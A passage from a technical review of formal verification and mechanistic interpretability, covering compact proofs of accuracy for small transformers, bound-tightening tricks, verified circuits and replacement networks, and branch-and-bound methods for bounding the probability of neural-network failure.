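The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. It uses 2²⁵ FLOPs, or two operations per possible list, which is far too few to run the network on each one. The sub-cubic proof needs 16 times less computation than the cubic proof, but the accuracy it proves falls much further. Variants that use cruder estimates for both attention and the direct path prove an accuracy of only 28.3%, and a few prove practically nothing.

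The 95.3% bound is rather loose compared with the networks' actual accuracy. The proof leaves about 789,000 lists uncertified and counts them as errors, but an average network gets only about 13,400 lists wrong, so it answers nearly all of the uncertified lists correctly.

It is fairer to compare this with other proofs of the same length. Someone who knew nothing about how the network works could run it on as many lists as the allowed computation covers and count the rest as wrong. Gross and colleagues use this as their baseline, and its bound rises in proportion to the computation. By their counts, 2²⁵ FLOPs would cover four of the 16.8 million lists, and the 2²¹ FLOPs allowed for a sub-cubic proof wouldn't cover one. A proved accuracy of 70% is a large improvement on that baseline.

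Gross and colleagues attribute the improvement to mechanistic understanding. They tried to measure how much of it each proof uses with unexplained dimensionality, the number of free values needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure the proof assumes is correct. A brute-force proof assumes no structure, so it needs 64 scores for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ values. The figure is about 2¹⁴ for the cubic proof, close to the 12,800 entries in the five lookup tables, and about 2¹³ for the sub-cubic proof.

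Across all the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, which seems about right, since they designed the strategies themselves and used what they knew about the networks to shorten the proofs. The clearest support comes from the copying table, where they lacked a detailed account of how the network's parameters produce the copying and also found no way to bound the table with less computation than multiplying it out in full.

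### Longer lists

Brute force is feasible for lists of four numbers, so the advantage of the cubic proof is clearer for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained further networks on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, again with 151 random starting points each, and applied the same strategies.

| Numbers in the list | Estimated true accuracy | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Brute-force FLOPs | Cubic FLOPs |
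|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.9% | 94.1% | 70.5% | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ |
| 10 | 99.9% | 91.4% | 67.4% | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ |
| 20 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ |

For lists of 20 numbers, the cubic proof took less than two minutes. Nobody can run the brute-force proof at that length, so the table's figure for true accuracy is an estimate from sampling. The 88.4% is a proved bound (setting aside rounding errors) on average accuracy over about 10³⁶ lists.

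The number of checks grows so slowly because a pure sequence of any length has at most three different numbers. Extra places only add more possible counts of the smaller number. Lengthening the lists from 4 numbers to 20 raises the number of checks from 178,816 to about 1.6 million, while the number of possible lists grows by a factor of 2⁹⁶. A larger range of numbers takes more computation. When Gross and colleagues doubled the range to 128 for lists of ten, the cubic proof took eight times as many FLOPs, as expected from cubic growth, and the bound fell from 91.4% to 88.2%.

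The bound also gets weaker as the lists get longer, probably partly because the second-largest number tends to be closer to the largest. In a random list of 4 numbers, the average difference between the two is about 13. In a list of 20 it is about 3, and the checks start to fail at differences that small. If one number is too close to the largest, the proof counts the whole list as wrong, even if the other 18 are far enough below it.

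The cubic bound also varies more between networks for longer lists, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points for lists of 5 and 4.0 points for lists of 20. The argument Q is the same for every network, so the differences come from the parameters learned in training.

### How far the method reaches

The experiment shows that a proof about a trained network can be much shorter than brute force and still give a useful bound. It is much weaker evidence that this works for networks people use in practice, because finding the largest number is a toy task with an exact definition of the right answer and a set of possible inputs that is easy to count. The proofs also do not cover floating-point error, which remains for later work.

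The architecture matters even more, because the averaging argument relies on the output of attention going straight into the scores. A mixed list then produces a weighted average of what the pure sequences produce. Ordinary transformers also have multi-layer perceptrons, which apply a nonlinear function to the output of attention, and layer normalisation, which rescales it. After either step, the result for a mixed list need not lie between the results for the pure sequences. A second attention layer causes a similar problem, since its attention scores depend on what the first layer has mixed together. Gross and colleagues expect their theorems to carry over to other tasks where a network must retrieve one element of a list, but larger architectures need new arguments.

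They don't claim to know how to scale the method up. They think whether such proofs can work for large models depends mostly on whether mechanistic interpretability can, because a compact proof needs a detailed and accurate account of the network. They also acknowledge that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into how these networks work. For now, the proofs are perhaps more useful for testing an explanation than for finding one.

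Work on larger or more realistic transformers has generally given narrower guarantees. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify how attention behaves within a bounded neighbourhood of one input, so their guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the input distribution. *BlockCert* (2025) applies to real language models, but its bound for a whole model combines errors measured on a set of prompts with an assumption about how much each block can amplify them. *BlockCert* explicitly states that it does not provide a formal guarantee for all possible inputs.

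## Why the bounds come out loose

The networks answer 99.92% of lists correctly, but the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% and the sub-cubic proof only 70.2%. A proof can fail to certify a correctly answered list for several reasons, and some are much easier to fix than others.

### One bad list fails its whole group

The earlier worked case, with largest number 50, final number 20 and two smaller numbers elsewhere, shows how much judging each group by its worst member loosens the bound. Because the check on 48 failed, the proof counts all 291 lists that contain a 48 but no 49 as errors. Checking those lists one at a time, with the same figures, would certify 288 of them, all but the three that contain two 48s.

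The remedy is to use smaller groups. If the proof checked each pair of smaller numbers instead of each number individually, it would certify those 288 lists, which are 3.8% of the case, but it would need 1,275 checks rather than 50.

### Combinations that cannot occur

Lists containing a 49 fail even when checked one at a time, and the relaxation may be the cause. Suppose that attending to a 49 adds only 10 points to a wrong answer, while attending to a 12 adds 43. In the list 49, 30, 50, 20, the 49 gets about 23% of the attention. The wrong answer then trails by about 3.1 points, so the network is right. A check that counts 43 points for the 49 instead of 10, as the sub-cubic check can, puts the wrong answer ahead by 4.6 points, and the list fails.

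Similar errors arise when a proof treats two parts of a network separately even though both depend on the same variable. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of f + g, where f = 10y, g = −10y + z, y is 0 or 1, and z is −1 or 1.

| y | z | f | g | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 | −11 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −9 | 1 |

The true minimum of f + g is −1. Minimising the parts separately gives 0 for f and −11 for g, a total of −11, because f takes its minimum at y = 0 and g at y = 1. If the rest of the network gave the right answer a lead of 5, the lead would never fall below 4, but the lower bound from the separate minima would be −6.

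Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss with what they call the mean+diff trick. For each value of y, they average g over z, which here gives −10y. They move this average over to f, where it cancels: 10y − 10y = 0. What remains of g is just z, with a minimum of −1. The two new minima are 0 and −1, and their sum is the true answer. In general, the trick uses

min (f + g) ≥ min [f(x, y) + ḡ(y)] + min [g(y, z) − ḡ(y)],

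where ḡ(y) is the average of g over z. The proof still never has to loop over x, y and z together. If g differs from its average by at most ε, the result is within 2ε of the true minimum, however strongly f and g depend on y. Separate minimisation has no such limit. Replacing the 10s in the example by 1,000s would give −1,001, with the true minimum still at −1.

Mean+diff can also give a looser bound than separate minimisation. Suppose f is always 0, and g is −10 when y = 0 but either 0 or 20 when y = 1. Separate minimisation gives the true minimum of −10. Mean+diff gives −20, because it adds the lowest average, −10 at y = 0, to the largest drop below an average, from 10 to 0 at y = 1. Both results are valid lower bounds, so it is safe to compute both and use the higher one.

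In the transformers, the shared variable is the wrong answer that threatens to win. The copying table and the direct path both add to its score, but what the direct path adds hardly changes with the final number in the list. A proof can therefore average the direct path over the final numbers, combine the average with the copying table, and assume the worst only about the small remainder. Leaving the trick out roughly halves the sub-cubic bound for lists of four:

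| Numbers in the list | Sub-cubic bound without mean+diff | With mean+diff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.9% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 40.5% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 53.9% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 48.6% | 56.1% |

Both versions take the same number of FLOPs, to the nearest power of two. The gain comes almost entirely from knowing what each part of the network varies with.

### What a simplified table leaves out

The sub-cubic proofs that approximate a lookup table use a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes the table as a sum of simple patterns, each made from one column and one row. Each pattern's size is called its singular value. For the table of attention to numbers, the first singular value averages about 7,800 and the second about 13, so the first pattern, in which attention rises with the number attended to, describes nearly the whole table. Using that pattern in place of the table saves little or no computation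 with a vocabulary of 64, but the amount of computation grows more slowly as the vocabulary gets larger.

The proof still has to bound the leftover. It can use the leftover's largest singular value, because two entries in the same row of a table never differ by more than √2 times that value. This limit is exact only if the whole leftover is in two entries of one row. In a 64 × 64 table of independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is about 22, but the largest difference within a row is usually between 6 and 7.

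For tables that are products of smaller matrices, Gross and colleagues found a better option, which they call the max row-diff trick. Each row of the product AB is a weighted sum of the rows of B, with the weights in the corresponding row of A. The trick takes the largest difference within each row of B, multiplies it by the absolute value of that row's weight, and adds up the results. For example, let the weights be 2 and 1, and the rows of B be (5, 4) and (0, 3). The product is (10, 11), with a difference of 1, and the trick gives a limit of 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. It ignores that the differences in the two rows have opposite signs and partly cancel, but it needs only one pass over each matrix.

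The choice between these options makes an enormous difference to the proved accuracy. Without any such simplification, the bound is 70.2%.

| Table simplified | Leftover bounded by SVD only | With the max row-diff trick |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to numbers | 28.4% | 67.5% |
| Direct path | 0.00034% | 63.3% |
| Both | 0.00034% | 61.0% |

An accuracy of 0.00034% means that the proof certifies around 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are probably lists that repeat one number four times, where it doesn't matter which position the model attends to. There are 64 such lists, and on average the copying table works only for numbers from about 7 up, which leaves 57. The direct path contributes very little to the scores in these networks, but the proof certifies so few lists because it has no tight, quickly computed bound on that contribution.

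### Assuming the worst about unexplained weights

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually test an explanation by ablation. They take the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant, replace their values with zeros, averages or values from another input, and see whether the network still works. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the table for attention to positions, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

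That is good evidence that attention to positions doesn't matter much, but it isn't a proof, because the real entries might still change the answer on some lists. A proof has to use a harsher version, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. It gives the unexplained parts the worst values they could take on any allowed input, and certifies an answer only if those values don't change it.

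An explanation that passes the ordinary test can easily fail a worst-case one. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched small image classifiers for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They first used the standard methods, which set the left-out components to zero or to their average. An automated verifier then checked whether each circuit still matched the network for all values the left-out components could take on inputs from a continuous region. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits passed, depending on the dataset and method.

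But when Hadad and colleagues used the verifier during the search, keeping a component whenever they couldn't prove that removing it was safe, every circuit passed. These circuits were about the same size as the others. They averaged 65.6 filters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, against 65.1 with zeros, and they were smaller on handwritten digits (17.0 neurons against 20.0). So an explanation can hold up under worst-case assumptions if people choose it with those assumptions in mind. The search took 3 to 90 minutes per circuit, though, while the standard methods took less than a second. Each guarantee also covers only a chosen set of reference inputs, and current verifiers can't handle large models.

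### Small errors that might add up

Pessimal ablation loosens the bound most when a network contains many small unexplained pieces. The table for attention to numbers is a product of four matrices, and a proof that uses less computation would simplify each matrix to its main pattern before multiplying. The leftovers are small and look like noise, but the proof must then bound their combined effect.

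As a rough estimate, suppose all entries of the four leftover matrices have the same size and differ only in sign. The network's internal vectors have 32 components, so each entry of the matrices' product is a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms. If the signs of the terms are random, most of the terms cancel and the sum is typically about 181 times the size of one term. If the signs all agree, the sum is 32,768 times that size. A proof that doesn't track the signs has to allow for the larger sum, which is about 181 times the typical one.

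In the real networks, Gross and colleagues found that the worst-case limit was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and that the resulting accuracy bound was trivial. The obvious way to show that the errors cancel is to multiply the matrices, which is the computation the proof was meant to avoid. A proof could use structure in the weights, such as a pattern that makes one part cancel another, but noise has no such pattern. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why small errors don't build up. In such cases, they suggest settling for estimates of typical behaviour, which come without a guarantee.

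One way to test whether the leftover is really noise is to replace it with random numbers that have similar statistics and compare the results. Jason Gross, who led the project, reports that the noise bound for the transformer they studied was about four standard deviations worse than the bound for random noise. He thinks the training distribution is the likely reason. In 15 out of 16 random lists of four, the largest number is 32 or more, so training improves the network's handling of large numbers much more than small ones. That would leave some structure in weights that otherwise look random.

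Gross also describes very preliminary results from other small networks, where bounds seemed to worsen about as steeply with random noise as they did in the proofs. If these results hold up, worst-case reasoning only partly explains why the bounds are loose, and many explanations too simple for a proof also leave out something real about the network.

Even when people know that errors cancel, they may not be able to use this in a short proof. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Unlike the networks that find the largest number, these contain a multi-layer perceptron, which has 512 neurons. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate the area under certain curves, each contributing one rectangle.

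Their proof uses a limit on the curve's slope, which never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from the point where a neuron measures the curve's height, the rectangle can be too high or too low by at most 2d. Adding up these limits takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the total holds for every pair of numbers at once. In the network they examined most closely, the actual error was 3% to 5% of the area, while the proved limits were 48% to 70%, roughly 11 to 16 times the actual error.

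A straight line shows where most of this factor could come from. Suppose we approximate the area under the line 2x between 0 and 1 with ten rectangles, each as high as the line at its midpoint. Every rectangle is too high on its left half and too low on its right half by the same amount, so the total error is zero. A bound that uses only the slope has to add these errors as if they all had the same sign, which gives 0.05. In the trained network, neurons cluster in some places and leave gaps in others, producing excesses and shortfalls that partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation efficiently.

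Their bounds are still useful evidence for the explanation. They trained 151 networks and calculated bounds for the 100 in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. Where the measured errors were small, the median proved limit was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. These bounds limit the error of the approximated areas, and a guarantee of accuracy would need a further argument.

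### Better explanations and tighter bounds

Gross and colleagues used the transformers that find the largest number to test whether a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound for proofs of the same length. The table of attention to numbers is closer to a single pattern in some of the 151 networks than in others. They measured this closeness by the ratio of the table's first singular value to its second, and compared it with the bounds from proofs that assume a single pattern.

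The bounds tended to be tighter where the ratio was higher. The trend was clearest for the proofs that use only an SVD to limit the leftover. For these proofs, an increase of 100 in the ratio went with an increase of about two percentage points in the bound as a share of true accuracy, and the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation between networks. Some of this correlation is built in, since the size of the leftover enters the bound directly. But it does show that a bound can be loose because the explanation fits a particular network badly, as well as because the proof is crude.

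Stronger evidence comes from Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They trained 100 small networks to combine permutations of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, a network has to name the one that has the same effect as performing both. A brute-force check of all 14,400 pairs showed that the networks get every one right.

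Two earlier teams had given different explanations of how networks do this. Wu and colleagues found a more detailed one, based on small sets of vectors that the rearrangements merely shuffle among themselves. Their proof turns the explanation into a bound in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its right answer beats every wrong answer. The symmetry of the idealised network makes this margin the same for every pair, so one run is enough.
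3. For each pair, find an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. Certify the pair if the margin is larger than this limit.

The average bound was 50.4%, but about half of the networks had bounds close to 100% and the rest had bounds of 0%. For 45 of the 100 networks, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The constant margin probably helps explain the split, because a network whose scores differ slightly too much from the ideal can fail on nearly all pairs at once.

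When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't fit the explanation of how they worked. In some, for example, a vector that should have been the same throughout a group of neurons varied. Excluding all 45 networks that didn't fit raised the average bound to 91.7%. That means the excluded networks, which Wu and colleagues did not yet understand, had an average bound of about zero, although they were just as accurate as the others.

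They also wrote a proof based on one of the earlier explanations, in which each neuron responds identically to certain families of rearrangements. The proof gave a bound of 0% for every network. The explanation correctly describes individual neurons but leaves open how they work together, and the proof assumed the worst about everything left open. Wu and colleagues don't conclude that the explanation was wrong, and they acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

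*Evaluating Explanations* recommends proofs of this kind for comparing rival explanations of a network. The results on permutations support this use mainly when a bound is tight. A short proof with a tight bound is strong evidence that the explanation captures what matters, because a sound proof can't give a bound above the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A vacuous bound, however, might come from a bad explanation, an incomplete one or a clumsy proof.

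### Larger models

For each of these proofs, people had to work out an explanation by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* instead starts from a crosscoder, whose features come from training, and so offers a general recipe for a proof. The main new source of looseness is that features interact. Many neurons apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero. If one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 1, but treating the features separately and adding the results gives 3.

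The proof keeps only the feature with the largest contribution at each neuron and counts the others as error. The paper uses this error to define an interaction metric, which multiplies the size of a smaller feature's contribution to the neuron by the size of the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards. In an ordinary crosscoder trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30% of the total contributions at an average neuron.

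Penalizing interactions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the model's activations. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but increased reconstruction error by 20%. In the model's second layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10% without a penalty. The stronger penalty roughly halved the performance of the full reconstruction in that layer.

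Reducing interactions lowers the error each layer adds, but the whole-model bound also depends on how much later layers can magnify that error. Suppose each layer of a 12-layer model adds an error of 0.01. If no layer can magnify the error it receives, the bound on the final error is 0.12. If every layer could double it, the bound is about 41. The real layers may rarely double an error, but the proof has to allow for doubling at every layer. This is one reason the crosscoder bounds for a whole model remain vacuous.

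*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) separates loose proofs from bad explanations within single layers of open language models such as GPT-2. The paper studies replacement networks, which imitate part of a language model using features that people can label. For each test sentence, Ladner and Althoff built a continuous set of internal values that included the effects of swapping words for synonyms. A verifier then proved an upper limit on the largest difference between the model and its replacement over this set, and a search for bad examples gave a lower limit.

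In GPT-2, both limits rose in later layers, so the replacements do get worse there and the increase isn't just a weakness of the verifier. Ladner and Althoff then retrained the replacement for layer 6 with the verifier's limit as part of the training objective, which lowered the proved upper limit by about 90%. The retrained replacement also used fewer features at a time. Adapting the explanation to the proof had also helped with the circuits in image classifiers.

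The labels that people would read off the replacement were still sensitive to small changes in the input. The verifier could guarantee that two or three of the 20 most active features for a sentence would stay among the most active, but not that the others would. Ladner and Althoff attribute this largely to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases when they replaced a single word with a synonym.

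The proofs for individual layers have not yet been joined into a proof about the whole model. The set of possible inputs often grows as it passes through attention and perceptron layers, until the resulting bounds are useless. Each layer's proof therefore starts from a new, smaller set, built from values the model produced on sample inputs. To connect the proofs, every possible output of one block must fit inside the set assumed for the next, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 that set is still about five times too small. Even a complete chain would cover only rewordings of one sentence, which would be a single case in a proof about the whole input distribution.

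## Continuous inputs: bounding the probability of failure by repeated splitting

Many networks take measurements as inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft. There are infinitely many possible inputs, and people rarely know in advance which groups of them will be easy to certify, so verifiers usually create the cases during the proof. A verifier starts with one case that contains every input and tries to bound the network's output on it. If the bound doesn't show whether the network behaves correctly, the verifier splits the case in two and tries again on each half.

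This procedure is called branch and bound. The cases are usually boxes, which give each input its own range, such as a speed between 100 and 200 metres per second and a distance between 2 and 3 kilometres. A box can be described with two numbers per input, and its probability is easy to compute for many distributions.

### Bounding the output on one box

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a network's computation with a range that is certain to contain it. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends and their upper ends separately. To subtract one range from another, it computes the new lower end as the first range's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the new upper end as the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. For a function that never decreases, such as ReLU, it applies the function to both ends. Doing this layer by layer through a network is called interval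 bound propagation.

Take a network with two inputs, x and y, both between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y), h₂ = ReLU(2x − y), output z = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose the network behaves correctly when z is at least 0. Over the whole square of inputs, x + y lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₁. The range of 2x − y is −1 to 2, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 2. The output is therefore between −2 and 2, which settles nothing. Cutting both inputs' ranges in half gives four boxes:

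| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | z | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | Undecided |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | Safe |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 | −1.5 to 1 | Undecided |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 2 | Undecided |

The last box is in fact safe. 2x − y is never negative there, so z = (x + y) − (2x − y) = 2y − x, which is never below 0. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −0.5 because it uses x = 0.5 for the smallest h₁ and x = 1 for the largest h₂. Proofs about transformers lose accuracy in the same way when they treat two parts of a network separately.

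Many verifiers therefore use a tighter method called CROWN, which bounds the output above and below with linear functions of the inputs instead of two fixed numbers. In the last box, both linear functions are 2y − x, so CROWN would prove the box safe. CROWN takes more computation than interval arithmetic, and it is still inexact wherever the value entering a ReLU could be either positive or negative.

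### From boxes to a probability

An ordinary verifier would stop as soon as it tried x = 1 and y = 0, because z is then −1 and the network fails. To bound the probability of failure, the splitting has to continue. Some boxes turn out to be safe throughout, and in others the network fails on every input. Adding up the probabilities of each kind gives

P(unsafe boxes) ≤ probability of failure ≤ 1 − P(safe boxes).

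The upper bound is the weighted sum from the hospital example, with a per-case bound of 0 for safe boxes and 1 for all others. The two bounds differ by the total probability of the undecided boxes.

The network above fails exactly when y is less than half of x. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, that happens 25% of the time. Splitting every undecided box into four, over and over, gives these bounds with interval arithmetic:

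| Side of the smallest boxes | Undecided boxes | Bounds on the probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 0% to 75% |
| 1/4 | 8 | 0% to 50% |
| 1/8 | 18 | 9.4% to 37.5% |
| 1/16 | 38 | 16.4% to 31.3% |
| 1/32 | 78 | 20.5% to 28.1% |

The last row takes 273 interval calculations in total. By then the undecided boxes form a thin band around the line between success and failure, so halving their sides roughly doubles the number of boxes and halves the gap between the bounds.

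The method needs much more computation as the number of inputs grows. For d inputs, the boundary between success and failure generally has d − 1 dimensions, so each halving multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2^(d−1). That factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five and 256 for nine. A network whose output depends mainly on a few of its inputs can take much less computation to analyse, if the verifier splits along those inputs.

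### How PV chooses what to split

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, turned this scheme into an algorithm called PV. It keeps a list of undecided boxes, which at first contains only the whole input space, and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of the most probable boxes from the list.
2. Use CROWN to bound the network's output on all of them in parallel.
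3. Add the probability of each settled box to the safe or the unsafe total.
4. Cut each of the other boxes in two along one input, and return the halves to the list.

PV therefore works on the most probable boxes first. Settling a box narrows the gap by exactly its probability, so the most probable box offers the largest possible gain. PV may cut a small but probable box many times before it cuts a huge one in a region where inputs rarely fall. This order is only a rule of thumb, because a probable box that lies across the boundary may need many cuts before any sizeable part of it is settled.

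PV chooses which input to split without considering probability. Its best heuristic, BaBSB, tries each input in turn, bounds the output on the two halves with quick interval arithmetic, and picks the input for which one of the halves comes closest to being settled, or is settled most clearly. A simpler alternative is to split the input with the widest range. PV then splits the chosen range in the middle. If the range has no upper limit, PV splits it at 1, then 2, then 4 and so on, leaving less and less probability in the unbounded part.

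This requires a distribution for which PV can compute the probability of any box. If the inputs are independent, that probability is the product of the probabilities of their ranges. PV can also use Bayesian networks, which describe a joint distribution by specifying how each variable depends on a few others. PV handles correlated normal inputs by writing them as a linear function of independent ones and adding that function to the front of the neural network.

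PV can also check statements that combine several probabilities. One example is demographic parity, a fairness criterion for networks that make decisions such as whom to hire. It requires the rate of positive decisions for a disadvantaged group to be at least a given fraction, often 80%, of the rate for the advantaged group. PV bounds each probability in this ratio separately and combines the bounds with interval arithmetic. It keeps splitting until the whole range for the ratio lies on one side of the required fraction.

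### When PV is sound and complete

PV is sound if its method for bounding the network's output is sound, as CROWN is. Its totals include only settled boxes, so a user can stop it at any time and still have valid bounds. These guarantees don't cover floating-point rounding errors. Boetius and colleagues note that the calculation would have to allow for them but leave that for later, as Gross and colleagues did with their own calculation.

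Completeness here means that PV eventually proves or refutes any statement about the probabilities. Boetius and colleagues prove this under four conditions:

- The bounds on the output must become arbitrarily tight as a box shrinks. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both satisfy this.
- The cuts must eventually shorten the range of every input. Cutting the longest side ensures this, but BaBSB might neglect one input forever.
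- PV must eventually get to every box that has a positive probability. Taking the most probable boxes first is enough, because cutting them makes the pieces less probable until the others have their turn.
- There must be no exact ties. The output may fall exactly on the boundary between success and failure only with probability zero, and the quantity in question must not exactly equal its threshold.

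For the two-neuron network, the bounds in the last row of the table prove that the probability of failure is more than 20% and at most 30%. But no amount of splitting would settle whether it is at most 25%, because that threshold ties with the true probability, and the bounds approach 25% from both sides without reaching it.

Boetius and colleagues used BaBSB in their main experiments because it was the fastest, even though the completeness proof doesn't cover it. Cutting the longest side every few steps restores the guarantee at a similar speed. In practice, the guarantee matters less than the running time, which completeness doesn't bound.

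### How fast PV is

FairSquare is the earlier tool closest to PV. It also adds up the probabilities of boxes, but it finds the boxes with a general-purpose logic solver. Boetius and colleagues compared the two tools on fairness problems about three tiny networks, with two or three inputs and one or two neurons. On the problems that both tools solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and FairSquare took 44. PV also solved four problems that FairSquare couldn't solve within 15 minutes, each in under a minute.

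A more realistic test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons. Earlier work used a tool called SpaceScanner to calculate how likely one of these networks is to give each of its five possible advisories when two of the inputs vary slightly. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes per problem on average, whereas PV took 21 seconds on a slower desktop computer without a graphics processor. SpaceScanner's code isn't public and the original test inputs weren't available, so Boetius and colleagues drew new inputs at random and compared their times with the published figure. The choice of inputs alone is unlikely to explain a nearly hundredfold difference.

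They also measured how often three ACAS Xu networks violate a safety property when the inputs are uniformly distributed. They compared PV with ProVe_SLR, which computes the exact rate, and ε-ProVe, which gives an upper bound that holds with 99.9% confidence.

| Network | PV, 10 seconds | PV, 1 minute | PV, 1 hour | ProVe_SLR | ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₄,₃ | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 3.61% (65 s) |
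| N₄,₉ | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0.73% (20 s) |
| N₅,₈ | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 4.52% (57 s) |

For two of the three networks, PV had a tighter upper bound after 10 seconds than ε-ProVe had after about a minute, and PV's bound is certain. For N₄,₉, ε-ProVe did better at first. In a larger set of 36 comparisons, PV was faster and gave a tighter bound in 13.

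Random testing would be much faster than any of these tools if certainty didn't matter. For N₅,₈, running the network on 10,000 random inputs takes seconds at most and would estimate the violation rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. PV takes an hour to reach a similar precision.

### The effect of adding inputs

Boetius and colleagues built MiniACSIncome, a set of test problems based on US census data, to find PV's limits. In each problem, a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the task is to check the network for demographic parity between the sexes. The smallest problem has only the person's sex as an input, and each larger one adds another input, such as age, education or weekly working hours.

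All these inputs take whole-number or categorical values, so brute force is possible in principle. But the number of combinations grows from 2 with one input to 38,000 with four and 2.4 billion with eight. Brute force was faster with up to three inputs, and PV was faster with four or more. PV solved every version with up to seven inputs in under 30 minutes, but with eight it ran past the one-hour limit.

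With four inputs, PV's running time hardly changed between a network of 10 neurons and one of 10,000. That fits the boundary argument, in which the amount of computation depends on the shape of the boundary between the two answers and not directly on the number of neurons. However, the larger networks were no more accurate on this task, so they may have learned equally simple boundaries. Network size could matter much more on a task that needs a large network.

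### Why exact answers are expensive

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) studied how hard it is to count the inputs on which a network violates a property. They treat inputs as numbers with finitely many digits, so the count is finite. Dividing the count by the total number of inputs gives the probability of failure under a uniform distribution.

They proved that this problem is #P-complete (pronounced "sharp P"). The class #P consists of counting problems in which it is easy to check whether a candidate should be counted, in this case by running the network once. A problem in the class is complete if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other one. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

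The proof uses logical formulas such as "(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)". Counting the ways to make such a formula true is a #P-complete problem. An earlier construction converts any such formula into a ReLU network, and Marzari and colleagues show that the network's violating inputs match the formula's solutions one to one, so counting the violations also counts the solutions. An annual competition for verifiers includes test networks of this type. Half of each network evaluates a formula, and the other half checks that every input is 0 or 1. With 100 variables, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of input values.

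The result concerns the hardest networks, and Boetius and colleagues point out that we can't infer from it which problems are solvable in practice. It also concerns exact counts. If a small chance of error is acceptable, an approximate answer can take little computation, as with the random-testing estimate for N₅,₈.

### Bounds that hold only with high probability

Marzari and colleagues first give an exact algorithm, which uses an ordinary verifier to check whether each box contains an input that violates the property and whether it contains one that satisfies it. The algorithm splits any box that contains both. On a small network with two input variables, each given to two decimal places, it finds that 8,951 of the 10,201 possible inputs violate the property, or 87.7%. For larger networks, the number of boxes soon becomes unmanageable.

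Their second algorithm, CountingProVe, saves time by following only one branch of the splitting:

1. Find some violations, and cut the input space at their median along one input.
2. Toss a coin to decide which half to keep.
3. Repeat until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count.
4. After s cuts, multiply that count by 2ˢ.

Each coin toss halves the expected number of violations that remain, however unevenly the cut divides them, so the estimate equals the true count on average. Cutting at the median only makes the estimates vary less.

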